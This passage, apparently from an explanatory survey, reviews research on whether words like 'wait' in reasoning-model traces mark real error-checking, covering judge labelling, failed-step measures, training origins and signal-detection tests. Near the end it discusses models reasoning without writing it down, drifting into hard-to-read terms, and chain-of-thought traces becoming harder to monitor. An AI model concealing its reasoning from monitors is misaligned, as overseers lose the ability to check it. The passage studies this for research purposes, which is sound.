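- **Other judges.** Three other language models agreed moderately to well with GPT-4o on calibration (kappa 0.56 to 0.81). If they also saw the answers, they could share its bias.
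- **Internal states.** A simple classifier could partly recover the calibration label from Qwen3-4B's internal activity, even among right answers alone. The researchers couldn't repeat this among wrong answers, because too few had the label.

The appendices include no run in which the judge labelled traces without seeing the correct answer. Relabelling even a few hundred traces this way would show how much of the 80 points remains.

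One experiment in the appendix avoids the problem because its main result doesn't depend on the judge. When the researchers told Qwen3-4B to let its confidence follow its reasoning, identify the right framework and notice missing information, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 84.8% to 90.6%. When they told it to express doubt at every step, accuracy fell to 80.2%. Under the first prompt, the judge's calibration label became only slightly more common, rising from 58.6% to 62.0% of traces, while expressed doubt fell from 55.0% to 33.8%. The first prompt improved accuracy, but the experiment can't show that calibration was the reason.

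Leakage is a smaller concern for self-correction because GPT-4o also applied that label to many traces with wrong answers. It labeled self-correction in 46.6% of the thinking models' text traces with correct answers and 29.7% of those with wrong ones. Having information about correctness may still have made GPT-4o more likely to label a revision as a correction when the answer was right.

### How much of a trace is review

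*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, by researchers at Meta and New York University, first appeared in September 2025 and then at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. The team studied ten models on 300 competition maths problems and the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, and the labellers never saw the correct answers.

They began with how much of a trace the model spends on review. A program cut each trace into chunks at phrases such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Let me verify". Another language model, Llama 4 Maverick, then read each chunk with five chunks of context on either side and labelled it as progress or review. Progress produces information that later steps use, while review rereads, checks, restates or undoes earlier work. The review ratio is the share of characters in review chunks:

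$$\text{review ratio} = \frac{\text{characters in review chunks}}{\text{all characters in the trace}}$$

The labels still depend partly on words, because listed phrases mark where chunks begin. A check without a listed phrase stays in the same chunk as the work around it. The researchers labelled 30 long traces themselves and classed 64% of the characters as review. Against their labels, Maverick's precision was about 98% and its recall about 84%, so it missed some review but rarely labelled other text as review.

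Among traces for the same question, those with a higher review ratio were less often correct in most models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception on maths, where its traces with more review were more often correct. The pattern was clearest on the hardest maths problems and inconsistent on science. On some easier problems, the DeepSeek models were also more accurate with more review. Whether the model gave a specific reason for each review, such as a mismatch between two values, had no consistent link with accuracy.

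These results are compatible with the 27-point advantage for self-correction, because a trace can contain a self-correction and still have a low review ratio. This happens when the model finds one error, fixes it and moves on. If the model instead confirms the same sum ten times, the trace has a high review ratio but no self-correction.

### The failed-step fraction

The researchers suspected that length and review were side effects of something else, namely how much of the trace went into attempts that came to nothing. To measure this, they asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to turn each trace into a graph. Each node is a step in the reasoning, and an arrow runs from one step to another if the later step uses information from the earlier one. Claude coloured successful steps blue and failed attempts pink. The failed-step fraction is

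$$\text{FSF} = \frac{\text{failed nodes}}{\text{all nodes}}$$

"Failed" here means the model abandoned the attempt. A trace can have only blue nodes and still end in a wrong answer if the model never abandoned its mistaken approach.

For an invented example, take a rectangle with perimeter 20 and area 21. The model has to find the longer side.

| Node | Step | Builds on | Colour | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
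| A | Problem statement | – | blue | – |
| B | The sides add up to 10 and multiply to 21 | A | blue | 100 |
| C | The diagonal must be √58 | B | pink | 120 |
| D | Looks for sides that fit the diagonal, then gives up | C | pink | 180 |
| E | "Alternatively", if one side is a, then a² − 10a + 21 = 0 | B | blue | 150 |
| F | So a is 3 or 7 | E | blue | 100 |
| G | "Let me check": 7 + 3 = 10 and 7 × 3 = 21 | F | blue | 100 |
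| H | Final answer: 7 | F, G | blue | 50 |

Two of the eight nodes are pink, so the failed-step fraction is 2/8, or 25%. If G is the only review chunk, the review ratio is 100/800, or 12.5%.

The transition word appears in E, the step that rescues the solution. The failed steps before it contain no marker. Counting "alternatively" shows that something failed, but the count would be the same whether the model had wasted two steps or two hundred.

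If the model now repeats its check in another 100 characters, the review ratio rises to 200/900, or 22%. The failed-step fraction falls to 2/9, also 22%, because the repeated check adds a blue node. The two measures can therefore move in opposite directions, and a model could lower its failed-step fraction by adding needless successful steps to its trace.

Across traces on the same question, those with a lower failed-step fraction were more often correct. This held for all ten models, on both maths and science. Length and review ratio were less consistent predictors. Even Claude 3.7, which was more accurate on maths when it reviewed more, was less accurate when its failed-step fraction was higher. Whether the first failure came early or late made little or no difference.

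### Choosing traces and editing them

If the failed-step fraction predicts correctness, it should be useful for choosing between several answers. The researchers tested this by sampling 64 traces per problem on AIME 2025 and using each measure to pick one. Picking the trace with the lowest failed-step fraction raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 13 points over a random pick, depending on the model. Picking the shortest trace, or the one with the least review, usually helped less.

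The paper presents this as causal evidence, but the researchers chose among traces that were already finished. The test shows that the measure predicts correctness well enough to be useful, but not whether failed steps cause wrong answers. AIME 2025 also has only 30 problems, and the error bars come from resampling the traces, so they don't include the uncertainty from having so few problems. On another set of maths problems, a Qwen model's accuracy fell to zero when the researchers chose the shortest trace or the one with the least review. They attribute this to memorised test questions, though blank or broken traces would be a simpler explanation.

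Their second experiment does intervene. They took 80 wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and located the first and last failed branches in each. They then cut the trace off after the failed branch and had the model continue from there eight times. They did the same with the branch removed, and again with a short summary in its place. The figures show how often the continuations reached the right answer:

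| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch removed | Summary instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B, first | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-oss-120B, last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Removing the branch helped by 8 to 14 points in every case. A summary helped almost as much in three of the four cases, which suggests that the full text of a failed attempt does more harm than the knowledge that it failed. A model can apparently write that it is trying a new approach and still be influenced by the old one.

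It would have been useful to also test cutting an equally long stretch of successful steps. The researchers selected only traces that had ended in wrong answers, so removing any long stretch might raise accuracy by giving the model a fresh start. This control would have shown how much of the gain came from removing failed steps in particular.

### The order of the phases

In the rectangle example, much depends on what the model does after it gets stuck. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, studied such sequences using a theory that the mathematician Alan Schoenfeld developed from recordings of people solving problems aloud. They had GPT-5 label 410,991 sentences from 15 models working on 100 Omni-MATH problems. It assigned each sentence to one of eight phases: Read, Analyze, Plan, Implement, Explore, Verify, Monitor or Answer.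 Its instructions did not include the correct answers. GPT-5 agreed with human labels on 86% of 7,067 sentences (kappa 0.83).

In their guidebook for annotators, the label for a sentence that starts with "wait" depends on what follows the word. "Wait" on its own is Monitor, a brief pause with no content. "Wait, but maybe" begins an Explore sentence, and "Wait, the problem says" begins a Read sentence. A sentence that starts with "Wait, we don't know" and names something still unknown is an example of Verify.

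To link phases to correctness, the researchers took 500 traces from five reasoning models and fitted a logistic regression. Its inputs were the length of the trace, the share of each phase, and the number of times each phase followed each other phase. The method, called Lasso, drops inputs that add little. These were some of the strongest links:

| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Explore followed by Monitor | +0.41 |
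| Explore followed by Analyze | +0.31 |
| Share of Verify | +0.21 |
| Total length | −0.36 |
| Explore followed by Answer | −0.41 |
| Explore followed by Verify | −0.45 |
| Share of Explore | −0.54 |

With the other inputs held fixed, a one-standard-deviation increase in Explore lowers the odds of a right answer by about 42%, since $e^{-0.54} \approx 0.58$. The same increase in moves from Explore to Monitor raises the odds by about 51%. Monitor consists mostly of phrases like "Hmm" and "Wait", so a bare "wait" after a tentative idea was associated with right answers in these traces, even though having many tentative ideas was associated with wrong ones. The researchers suggest that in successful solutions the model stops to reconsider after exploring, while in unsuccessful ones it checks or answers too soon.

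The data don't fully support this explanation. The regression uses more than 70 inputs for 500 traces and doesn't control for the individual problem, and the researchers report no test of its predictions on new traces. The explanation also depends on distinguishing Monitor from Verify. Monitor after Explore has one of the largest positive coefficients and Verify after Explore has one of the largest negative ones, but GPT-5 labelled 12% of the sentences that humans called Monitor as Verify.

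### Switch words against the state of the solution

Whether abandoning an approach is a mistake depends on whether it could still have worked. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on logic-grid puzzles, planning problems, and the 24 Game (combining given numbers to make 24), where a program can check it. A language model translated each step of a trace into a standard form. A program then built a tree of what the solver, Qwen3-8B, had established so far and checked whether a correct solution was still reachable from each branch.

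They compared the tree with switch words such as "alternatively", which earlier work had used to detect underthinking. In half of the steps that the words flagged, the model was right to move on because the branch it was leaving could no longer lead to a solution. But when four human annotators reviewed the flagged steps, they confirmed underthinking in 32% of those the tree flagged, only slightly more than the 27% for the words.

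The tree separated wrong traces from right ones better than switch words did. Length and task alone ranked a random wrong trace above a random right one 86% of the time. Adding counts of the tree's 11 failure types improved on this more than adding switch words and four other simple signals combined. But leakage affects this comparison too, this time by design. One failure type is committing to an answer that the task or the model's own results contradict, and another is continuing to search after finding a correct, complete solution. The program has to know whether an answer is correct to detect either one, but not to count words.

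The failure types that don't depend on the final answer are more informative. Traces containing a step that the model's earlier results did not permit had 2.9 times the odds of ending in a wrong answer, compared with traces of the same length on the same task. For traces that abandoned a workable branch, the odds were only 1.07 times as high, because the model usually came back to the branch or found another route, though these detours used many tokens. This is hard to reconcile with the stronger link found for the failed-step fraction, which counts every abandoned step as a failure, even when the model was right to abandon it. The two studies used different models and tasks, and *ARBOR* adjusted for length, so the stronger link may come partly from attempts that would have failed anyway.

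## Does "wait" mean the same thing in every model?

A judge can apply a label like "self-correction" to any model's trace, but a count of "wait" also depends on whether training has made the model tend to write that word. Two models could check their work equally often and still have very different counts.

### Reflective text before reinforcement learning

DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero came to use "wait" more during reinforcement learning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model DeepSeek had started from, on 500 questions from the MATH dataset. The base model already produced what the researchers call a decent amount of self-reflection. In a response about Pascal's triangle, it writes "awkward silence" as a stage direction, followed by "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." That looks more like an imitation of an internet comment than a trained method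 of checking.

DeepSeek-V3-Base is a better test than the Qwen2.5 models that most reproductions used. Qwen2.5 models readily answer a bare question, and the researchers suspect these models were pretrained partly on questions paired with answers. DeepSeek-V3-Base was the least likely of the tested models to answer a bare question, so its reflective text probably came from ordinary pretraining.

In the same paper, the average correct response grew from 621 characters in DeepSeek-V3-Base to 4,965 in R1-Zero, and the average incorrect one from 1,039 to 8,206, both about eightfold increases. In DeepSeek's original count, its ten reflective words became 5 to 7 times as frequent per response, so they may not have become more frequent relative to response length. This comparison is rough because the two sets of figures come from different questions. It also doesn't apply to "wait" alone, which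 was almost absent at the start.

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), by the company Essential AI, tested whether models can notice and correct errors, the ability that words like "wait" suggest. The researchers gave 40 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2, the predecessor of OLMo-3, worked solutions with a planted error. They added "Wait," at the end and let the model continue. One early checkpoint went on with "we forgot the cow!" and corrected the total. The researchers used six sets of tasks, for 240 combinations of task set and checkpoint. The model recovered from at least one planted error in 231 of these combinations, and from at least one of its own errors in 154.

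One recovery is weak evidence of reflection, since the largest set had 9,070 items and the team counted every right answer as reflection, even when the model never mentioned the error. The trend is better evidence, because models with more pretraining recovered from planted errors more often and acknowledged them more often. For the models' own errors, acknowledgement rose with training more reliably than correction did. A partly trained model can apparently learn to write that something is wrong before it learns to correct it.

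In these experiments, the researchers supplied the "Wait,". OLMo-2 rarely uses the word when it writes freely. *Inherited, Not Invented* measured 0.16 uses per 1,000 tokens in the finished 7-billion-parameter base model and none in the models its developers trained from it. So a model can make use of "wait" when someone else supplies it, even if it rarely writes the word itself.

### Where the habit comes from

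To find the origin of the habit, *Inherited, Not Invented* mapped 120 endpoints, meaning released or final models, and measured how often each wrote "wait" on problems from MATH-500. Where possible, the researchers also measured the model that each one had started from. These are the results for the 54 models they sorted by training route:

| Training route | Models that write "wait" | Median per 1,000 tokens |
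|---|---|---|
| Zero-RL from a base without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on traces, base without the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Further training of a base that writes it | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| Reinforcement learning where the word was already in use | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |
| Starting model unavailable | 4 of 4 | 4.24 |

For the zero-RL runs, the researchers set a threshold of 0.05 uses of "wait" per 1,000 tokens, or one in every 20,000. Seventeen of the 18 runs ended below that threshold, while accuracy across all 18 rose by a median of 42.9 points. The clearest case is Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, whose accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4% and which wrote "wait" 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens.

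The accuracy gains partly reflect how the researchers prompted the base models. They measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 16.9% before training and 76.0% after. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports that the same base model scored 69.0% on MATH-500 without a prompt template and 0% with DeepSeek's template. Much of the 59-point gain may therefore come from learning to handle the prompt, which wouldn't require any self-checking. Prompting is a weaker explanation for Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B's gain. Its base model reached 50.4% in the most favourable set-up that *Inherited, Not Invented* reports, so at least 40 points of improvement remain, with almost no use of "wait".

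A model could also have learned to check its work using different words. The researchers looked for substitutes in three of their own zero-RL runs, and "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" were missing too. Nearly every listed opener that did appear was "however". This rules out the obvious replacements, but a model could still check its work without saying so.

The exception among the 18 is General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B. Its base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, and the trained model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000, mostly in real self-corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." That is still less than a tenth of the usual rate for a model fine-tuned on traces. The researchers suggest that the word was latent in the base model, whose pretraining included a stage with more reasoning and synthetic data. Consistent with this, when they trained the same base model with their own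 recipe, the rate rose briefly from 0.02 to 0.08 and then fell back to 0.03.

OLMo-3 began using "wait" often during mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and the final base model in which the developers used more carefully selected data, including reasoning traces. The word appeared at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens throughout general pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training. MATH-500 accuracy rose from 0.1% to 35.7% during mid-training. Much else in the data changed at the same time, so the timing doesn't prove that the reasoning traces made the word more common.

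In a smaller experiment that comes closer to proof, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which doesn't use "wait", on correct solutions in which sentences opened with "Wait,". The model wrote "wait" 1.60 times per 1,000 tokens after training on 64 solutions, and 7.52 times after 512. When they deleted the word from the same 512 solutions, the rate was 0.03. A few hundred examples are enough to make a model write "wait" more often than most reasoning models do.

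These results don't settle what happened in R1-Zero, because *Inherited, Not Invented* did not measure how often DeepSeek-V3-Base writes "wait". The base model wrote it at least occasionally, so reinforcement learning probably amplified an existing tendency. The trained model could still have learned to use the word at better moments.

### Recipes that multiply the word or erase it

Further training can raise or lower the rate at which a model that already writes "wait" uses the word. OLMo-3's zero-RL run raised the rate 2.5-fold, and a similar run on Xiaomi's MiMo-7B raised it from 4.95 to 6.62 per 1,000 tokens. But when the researchers trained the OLMo-3 base model for 400 steps with their own version of the algorithm, the rate fell to 0.81 times its starting value, compared with 1.58 times at the same step of the released run. Their version had no KL penalty, which discourages a model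 from drifting away from its starting point. A second version with a small penalty gave an inconclusive result, so it's still unclear which part of the recipe makes the difference.

The released OLMo-3 run also changed how the model used "wait". On one problem that both the base model and the final checkpoint solved, the word appears 10 times in 2,162 tokens before training and 36 times in 2,764 tokens after. The base model writes "Wait, is that correct?", while the final checkpoint also writes "Wait, 2 is 2/1", which restates something that was already right. Over the whole run, sentences that open with "wait" shrank from 11.8 to 6.1 words on average, and repetitions like "Wait, wait" became more common.

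Reinforcement learning can also remove the word. The researchers took the model they had taught to write "wait" 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens and trained it for 400 steps with their recipe. It then never wrote the word in about 3 million tokens, and its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

Response length could have explained why the word disappeared. Before this training, 48.4% of responses reached the limit of 3,072 tokens and so earned no reward, which would penalise anything common in long responses. The researchers repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens and looked only at finished responses. The word still disappeared almost entirely, while accuracy rose from 43.9% to 68.2%. They conclude that the training penalised the word itself.

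A simpler explanation may be that training removed "Wait," because it only served to open sentences in the example solutions. When the researchers replaced it with "Next," in the same text, reinforcement learning removed 88% of those openers too. This would explain why accuracy didn't fall, but it would leave open whether the same training method also removes a "wait" that introduces a useful check.

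### Comparing counts between models

Three models that started from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B, show how little a comparison of counts can reveal:

| Model | Training | MATH-500 | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | zero-RL | 91.4% | under 0.01 |
| QwQ-32B | initial fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 89.6% | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | fine-tuning on R1's traces | 89.5% | 3.25 |

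The three models have almost the same accuracy, but two of them write "wait" thousands of times per million tokens and the other hardly ever does. Using the word's frequency to measure reasoning skill would rank the most accurate model last. Newer models don't support such a ranking either. For example, Qwen3.8-27B scored 96.4% while using "wait" 0.91 times per 1,000 tokens, about a fifth of QwQ-32B's rate.

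The choice of word matters as much as the rate. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, which NVIDIA fine-tuned on traces from a later version of R1, is the exception among the 14 fine-tuned models in the first table. It writes "wait" only 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens, but it opens sentences with "but" 98.3 times and with "perhaps" 28.1 times. If we counted only "wait", it would seem to barely reflect. DeepSeek's list includes "but", so the model would score at least 98 on that list, compared with about 26 for OLMo-3 at the end of its zero-RL run.

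Sampling temperature can change the comparison too, even between two versions of one model. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.6 barely changed the rate in OLMo-3's base model but multiplied the rate after zero-RL by six. Training therefore increased the rate 15-fold at 0.6, compared with 2.5-fold at 1.0. Stuck responses may account for part of that, since the trained model reached the length limit more often than the base model.

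How often a model writes "wait" also depends on the task. At the end of the same run, OLMo-3 wrote it 17.1 times per 1,000 tokens on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and 7.4 times on the much harder AIME 2024. If the word simply tracked difficulty, the rate should have been higher on AIME. On MMLU-Pro science questions, with worked examples in the prompt, the rate was only 0.22.

If one model writes "wait" three times as often as another, the most likely explanations are its training data, its training recipe and how the researchers sampled it. Comparing right and wrong traces from a single model avoids most of these differences if the settings stay the same. Even then, there is no reason to expect a threshold that works for one model to work for another. SELFDOUBT uses a separate dictionary for each model, which is a sensible way to handle differences in wording, but a dictionary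 can't show how much evidence each word gives about whether an answer is correct.

### Testing what the word signals

*Inherited, Not Invented* measured the evidence directly by planting errors. For each problem, the researchers wrote out the first few steps of a correct solution and made a copy with one arithmetic mistake, such as 6 × 14 = 74 instead of 84. The model continued from each version, and a program checked whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. The test doesn't use an LLM judge, so the errors found in the 60-sentence audit can't affect it.

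The share of wrong versions followed by "wait" is the hit rate, $H$, and the share of correct versions followed by it is the false-alarm rate, $F$. In OLMo-3, both rose during zero-RL:

| | After an error ($H$) | After correct steps ($F$) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After | 73.7% | 25.4% |

If the model had simply begun to write "wait" everywhere, both rates would also have risen. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint sounds or lights, separates this possibility from a real improvement in detection. It uses two quantities:

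$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. The sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well the word separates wrong steps from right ones, and it is zero if "wait" is equally likely after both. The criterion, $c$, measures the model's overall tendency to write "wait". It is high when the model uses the word rarely and negative when the model uses it often.

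Before reinforcement learning, $z(0.471)$ is −0.073 and $z(0.199)$ is −0.845, so

$$d' = -0.073 + 0.845 \approx 0.77 \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(-0.073 - 0.845) \approx 0.46$$

Afterwards, $z(0.737)$ is 0.634 and $z(0.254)$ is −0.662. That gives a $d'$ of about 1.30 (the paper reports 1.29, using unrounded rates) and a $c$ of 0.01. The model writes "wait" more readily than before, and the word better separates errors from correct steps.

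The researchers had predicted the opposite. In human languages, words that become very frequent tend to lose some of their meaning, and they expected frequent use to weaken the link between "wait" and errors in the same way. The result met the standard they had set in advance for what would count against the prediction. It is also some evidence that the word is more than a matter of style, at least in this model.

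#### From the test to a probability

Someone reading a trace wants to know the reverse of what the test measures, namely how likely it is that a step is wrong, given that the model has just written "wait". That depends on how common errors are. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 steps are wrong:

| | "Wait" after a wrong step | "Wait" after a correct step | Chance of an error, given "wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
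| Before reinforcement learning | 47 of 100 | 179 of 900 | 47/226 = 21% |
| After | 74 of 100 | 229 of 900 | 74/303 = 24% |

When the word appears, the chance that the preceding step is wrong rises from 10% to 21% before training and to 24% after, so even after training roughly three out of four uses follow a correct step. The gain in sensitivity makes only a small difference because correct steps are much more common than errors, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. The word's absence becomes somewhat better evidence that a step is correct, with the chance of an error falling from 6.8% before training to 3.8% after.

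The share of wrong steps affects what "wait" indicates far more than the change in how the word is used. At the trained model's rates, the chance of an error when "wait" appears would be 3% if 1% of steps were wrong and 55% if 30% were wrong. An error is therefore much more likely when the same model writes "wait" on a hard problem than on an easy one.

A better model also makes fewer mistakes, which could make "wait" a less reliable sign of one. If reinforcement learning had cut the share of wrong steps from 10% to 5%, the chance of an error after "wait" would have dropped to 13%, despite the improved sensitivity.

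#### Other models, and what the test leaves out

Two other OLMo models did not change in the same way. Both had already gone through fine-tuning on traces before reinforcement learning. For these, the paper reports results for any marker on a longer list, which includes "hmm" and "actually" as well as "wait":

| Model | $d'$ before | $d'$ after | $c$ before | $c$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B, zero-RL | 0.57 | 1.09 | 0.11 | −0.24 |
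| OLMo-3 7B Think | 0.82 | 1.02 | −0.14 | −0.19 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B Think | 0.97 | 0.86 | −0.20 | −0.05 |

In the largest model, the markers became slightly less frequent after both kinds of step, and their sensitivity did not clearly change. The researchers had wrongly predicted that this model would also write markers more readily after training. In the first row, the pooled list has lower sensitivity than "wait" alone at both points, so adding words made the list worse at detecting errors.

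The planted mistakes were all arithmetic. A model that notices the error in 6 × 14 = 74 may not notice that it has misread the question or chosen a method that can't work, and those errors probably matter more on hard problems. The model also didn't necessarily make the planted mistake, and its own mistakes are likely to be ones it finds convincing. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* found that its models had more trouble with their own errors than with planted ones. But it chose questions that every checkpoint of a given size had failed, which made that comparison harder.

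All the problems were in English, and the models had at most 32 billion parameters. Each OLMo series also came from a single training run, so another run with the same recipe might have turned out differently. The researchers planned to test whether automated monitors that treat "wait" as a sign of doubt become less precise during training, but they did not do so. They recommend measuring the word's hit and false-alarm rates again for each checkpoint. This takes little effort because it needs only sampled text and a list of spellings, but it does require access to the model's actual trace and the ability to make the model continue from a chosen point.

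### Unfamiliar words and hidden traces

Every method so far assumes that a model expresses doubt in ordinary English. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer doesn't require that. *Inherited, Not Invented*, citing a 2025 paper by Schoen and colleagues, reports that OpenAI's o3 developed hard-to-read terms that became more frequent over reinforcement learning. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Unintelligibility Is Ours* quotes an example, "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The commenter doubts that this is an efficient shorthand, since it repeats a word, and compares it to the way a language drifts when nothing keeps it stable.

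On text like this, a word list misses any doubt that the model expresses in its own terms, and it may count a familiar word that no longer has its usual function. OLMo-3's dropped commas and chains of "Wait, wait" are a mild form of the same drift, but the word stayed recognisable and kept its link to errors. Only testing could show whether the same is true of o3's "disclaim". DeepSeek-R1-Zero also mixed languages within its traces, and an English list would miss a Chinese phrase for "wait".

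Models may do some of their reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining and some architecture changes improve how well models reason this way, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling what they write in the trace. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but they expect traces to become harder to monitor as models become more capable. The first finding means that a stronger model may do more of its checking silently, so its count of words like "wait" could fall even as it checks itself more.

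Outsiders never see the reasoning traces of many commercial models, so they can't count the words in them. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini describes a long "internal" chain of thought, and SELFDOUBT had only summaries for three of its seven models. A summary might turn "Wait, I counted those twice" into "corrected a double count", which keeps the correction but loses the marker. It might also leave out a check that changed nothing.

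The wording of a summary depends on the system that wrote it. The wide gap in hedging between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the SELFDOUBT data could reflect how confident the two models are, how they phrase their reasoning, or only how their developers produce summaries. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations without the original traces. They can't use the injected-error test either, because it requires them to insert a mistake into the reasoning and read what follows.

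## Do the words mark real changes of mind?

A model can write "wait" after a mistake and still reach the same answer. The injected-error test measures when the word appears, but not what happens to the answer afterwards. Sometimes a change of mind is visible in the text because the model states one answer and later a different one. It can also happen before the model has stated any answer, and researchers then have to infer it from the model's internal activity or interrupt the trace and ask for an answer.

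### Successive answers in one trace

A candidate answer is an answer that a model states in its trace before its final one. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used candidate answers, rather than a word list, to look for changes of mind. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. They then used a language model to go through each trace line by line, alongside the problem, and record every line that gave an answer or left only a trivial step, such as reducing a fraction. A separate program checked whether the answers were right.

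The researchers call the text between two successive candidates a reflection, and they sort reflections by what happened to the answer. If the right answer is 24, the five types look like this:

| Change | Example | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Right to right | 24, then 24 | confirmatory |
| Wrong to the same wrong answer | 28, then 28 | confirmatory |
| Wrong to right | 28, then 24 | corrective |
| Wrong to a different wrong answer | 28, then 26 | neither |
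| Right to wrong | 24, then 28 | neither |

Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and for most models fewer than 2% were corrective. Human annotators approved about 94% of a sample of 426 candidates. They saw only the candidates the language model had found, so the check would not have revealed any it missed.

Kang and colleagues also compared the accuracy of the first candidate with that of the final answer, averaged over the five problem sets. The last column below divides the gain by the share of first answers that were wrong:

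| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Gain (points) | Gain as a share of first errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 1.5 | 14% |
| Magistral-Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 3.0 | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 3.5 | 19% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 1.6 | 8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 3.1 | 15% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 2.4 | 11% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 2.8 | 7% |
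| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 2.9 | 8% |

Final accuracy clearly depends mostly on the first answer. But the 2% figure understates how often the models correct themselves, because every restatement of an answer counts as another reflection. A trace that corrects its answer from 28 to 24 and then repeats 24 nine times has one corrective reflection in ten, even though it fixed its only error. The models fixed between 7% and 19% of their wrong first answers, after subtracting the right answers they changed to wrong ones.

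Some of those repairs may not be real, because the program may have marked some early answers on MATH-500 wrong for being incomplete or in an unexpected form. Qwen3-8B improved from 92.2% to 97.4% on MATH-500, where answers can be fractions or algebraic expressions, but only from 81.7% to 82.1% on AIME 2024, where every answer is a whole number.

#### Training on corrections

Training two models on more examples of self-correction made no clear difference to how often they corrected themselves. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on sets of traces in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% contained a wrong answer that the model then corrected. With every set, the chance that a wrong candidate answer was followed by a right one stayed between about 4% and 6%.

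Training on traces with more reflection raised accuracy, mainly by improving the models' first answers. The researchers cut training traces after one to six candidate answers and kept the total number of training tokens equal. Models fine-tuned on traces with six candidates scored about 4 points higher than models fine-tuned on traces with one, and they wrote much more text after their first answer. Of those points, 3.75 came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. Because accuracy and reflective text rose together, researchers could easily mistake the extra text for the cause of the gain.

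#### More restatements on easy problems

All eight models except gpt-oss-20b and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave more candidate answers per trace on MATH-500 than on the much harder AIME tests. Qwen3-8B, for example, averaged 6.9 on MATH-500, 4.3 on AIME 2024 and 3.7 on AIME 2025. Kang and colleagues conclude that models reflect more on easy problems and that reflection is poorly matched to difficulty.

Although most of these models restated their answers to easy problems more often, all eight wrote more after their first answer on both AIME tests than on the easier MATH-500. Qwen3-8B, for example, averaged 3,676 tokens after its first answer on AIME 2024 and 2,345 on MATH-500.

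This method also ignores all text before the first candidate answer, which was about three-quarters of Qwen3-8B's text on AIME 2024. It would therefore miss any "wait" that corrected an intermediate step there.

### Rechecking and rethinking

Long, Jiang and colleagues (*Self-Verification Dilemma*, 2026) had GPT-5 label every step in traces from four models. A step counted as reflective only if it explicitly referred to the model's own reasoning, as in "let me reconsider". Reflective steps often made up about a third or more of a trace. The share was highest on MATH-500 for all four models, which fits Kang and colleagues' finding about easy problems.

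GPT-5 then divided the reflective steps into two kinds. A recheck tests a result the model already has, for example by repeating a calculation. A rethink revises the strategy, for example by dropping an assumption or trying another method. In Qwen3-8B's traces, rechecks made up 40% to 58% of reflective steps, depending on the problem set, and 85% to 95% of the rechecks only confirmed the earlier result.

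The other 5% to 15% of rechecks found an error, well above the 2% rate of corrective reflections in *First Try Matters*. The two figures are compatible because a model can correct many intermediate results without ever stating a wrong answer. Rethinks, which are changes of direction by definition, may also account for up to 60% of reflective steps on some problem sets. "Mostly confirmatory" is therefore a fair description of rechecking, but not of reflection as a whole.

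A high rate of confirmation doesn't show that the checks are poor, either. Suppose a model rechecks 100 results, 10 of which are wrong. A perfect checker would confirm 90 of them, and one that missed half the errors would confirm 95. Both rates fall within the range that Long and colleagues report. To tell the two checkers apart, researchers need to know how many of the results were wrong.

Long and colleagues do have other evidence that many rechecks are unnecessary. They built a system that predicts from similar past cases whether a recheck will find anything, and prompts the model to move on if it probably won't. The system cut token use by up to 20.3% with about the same accuracy.

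### When almost every solution gets checked

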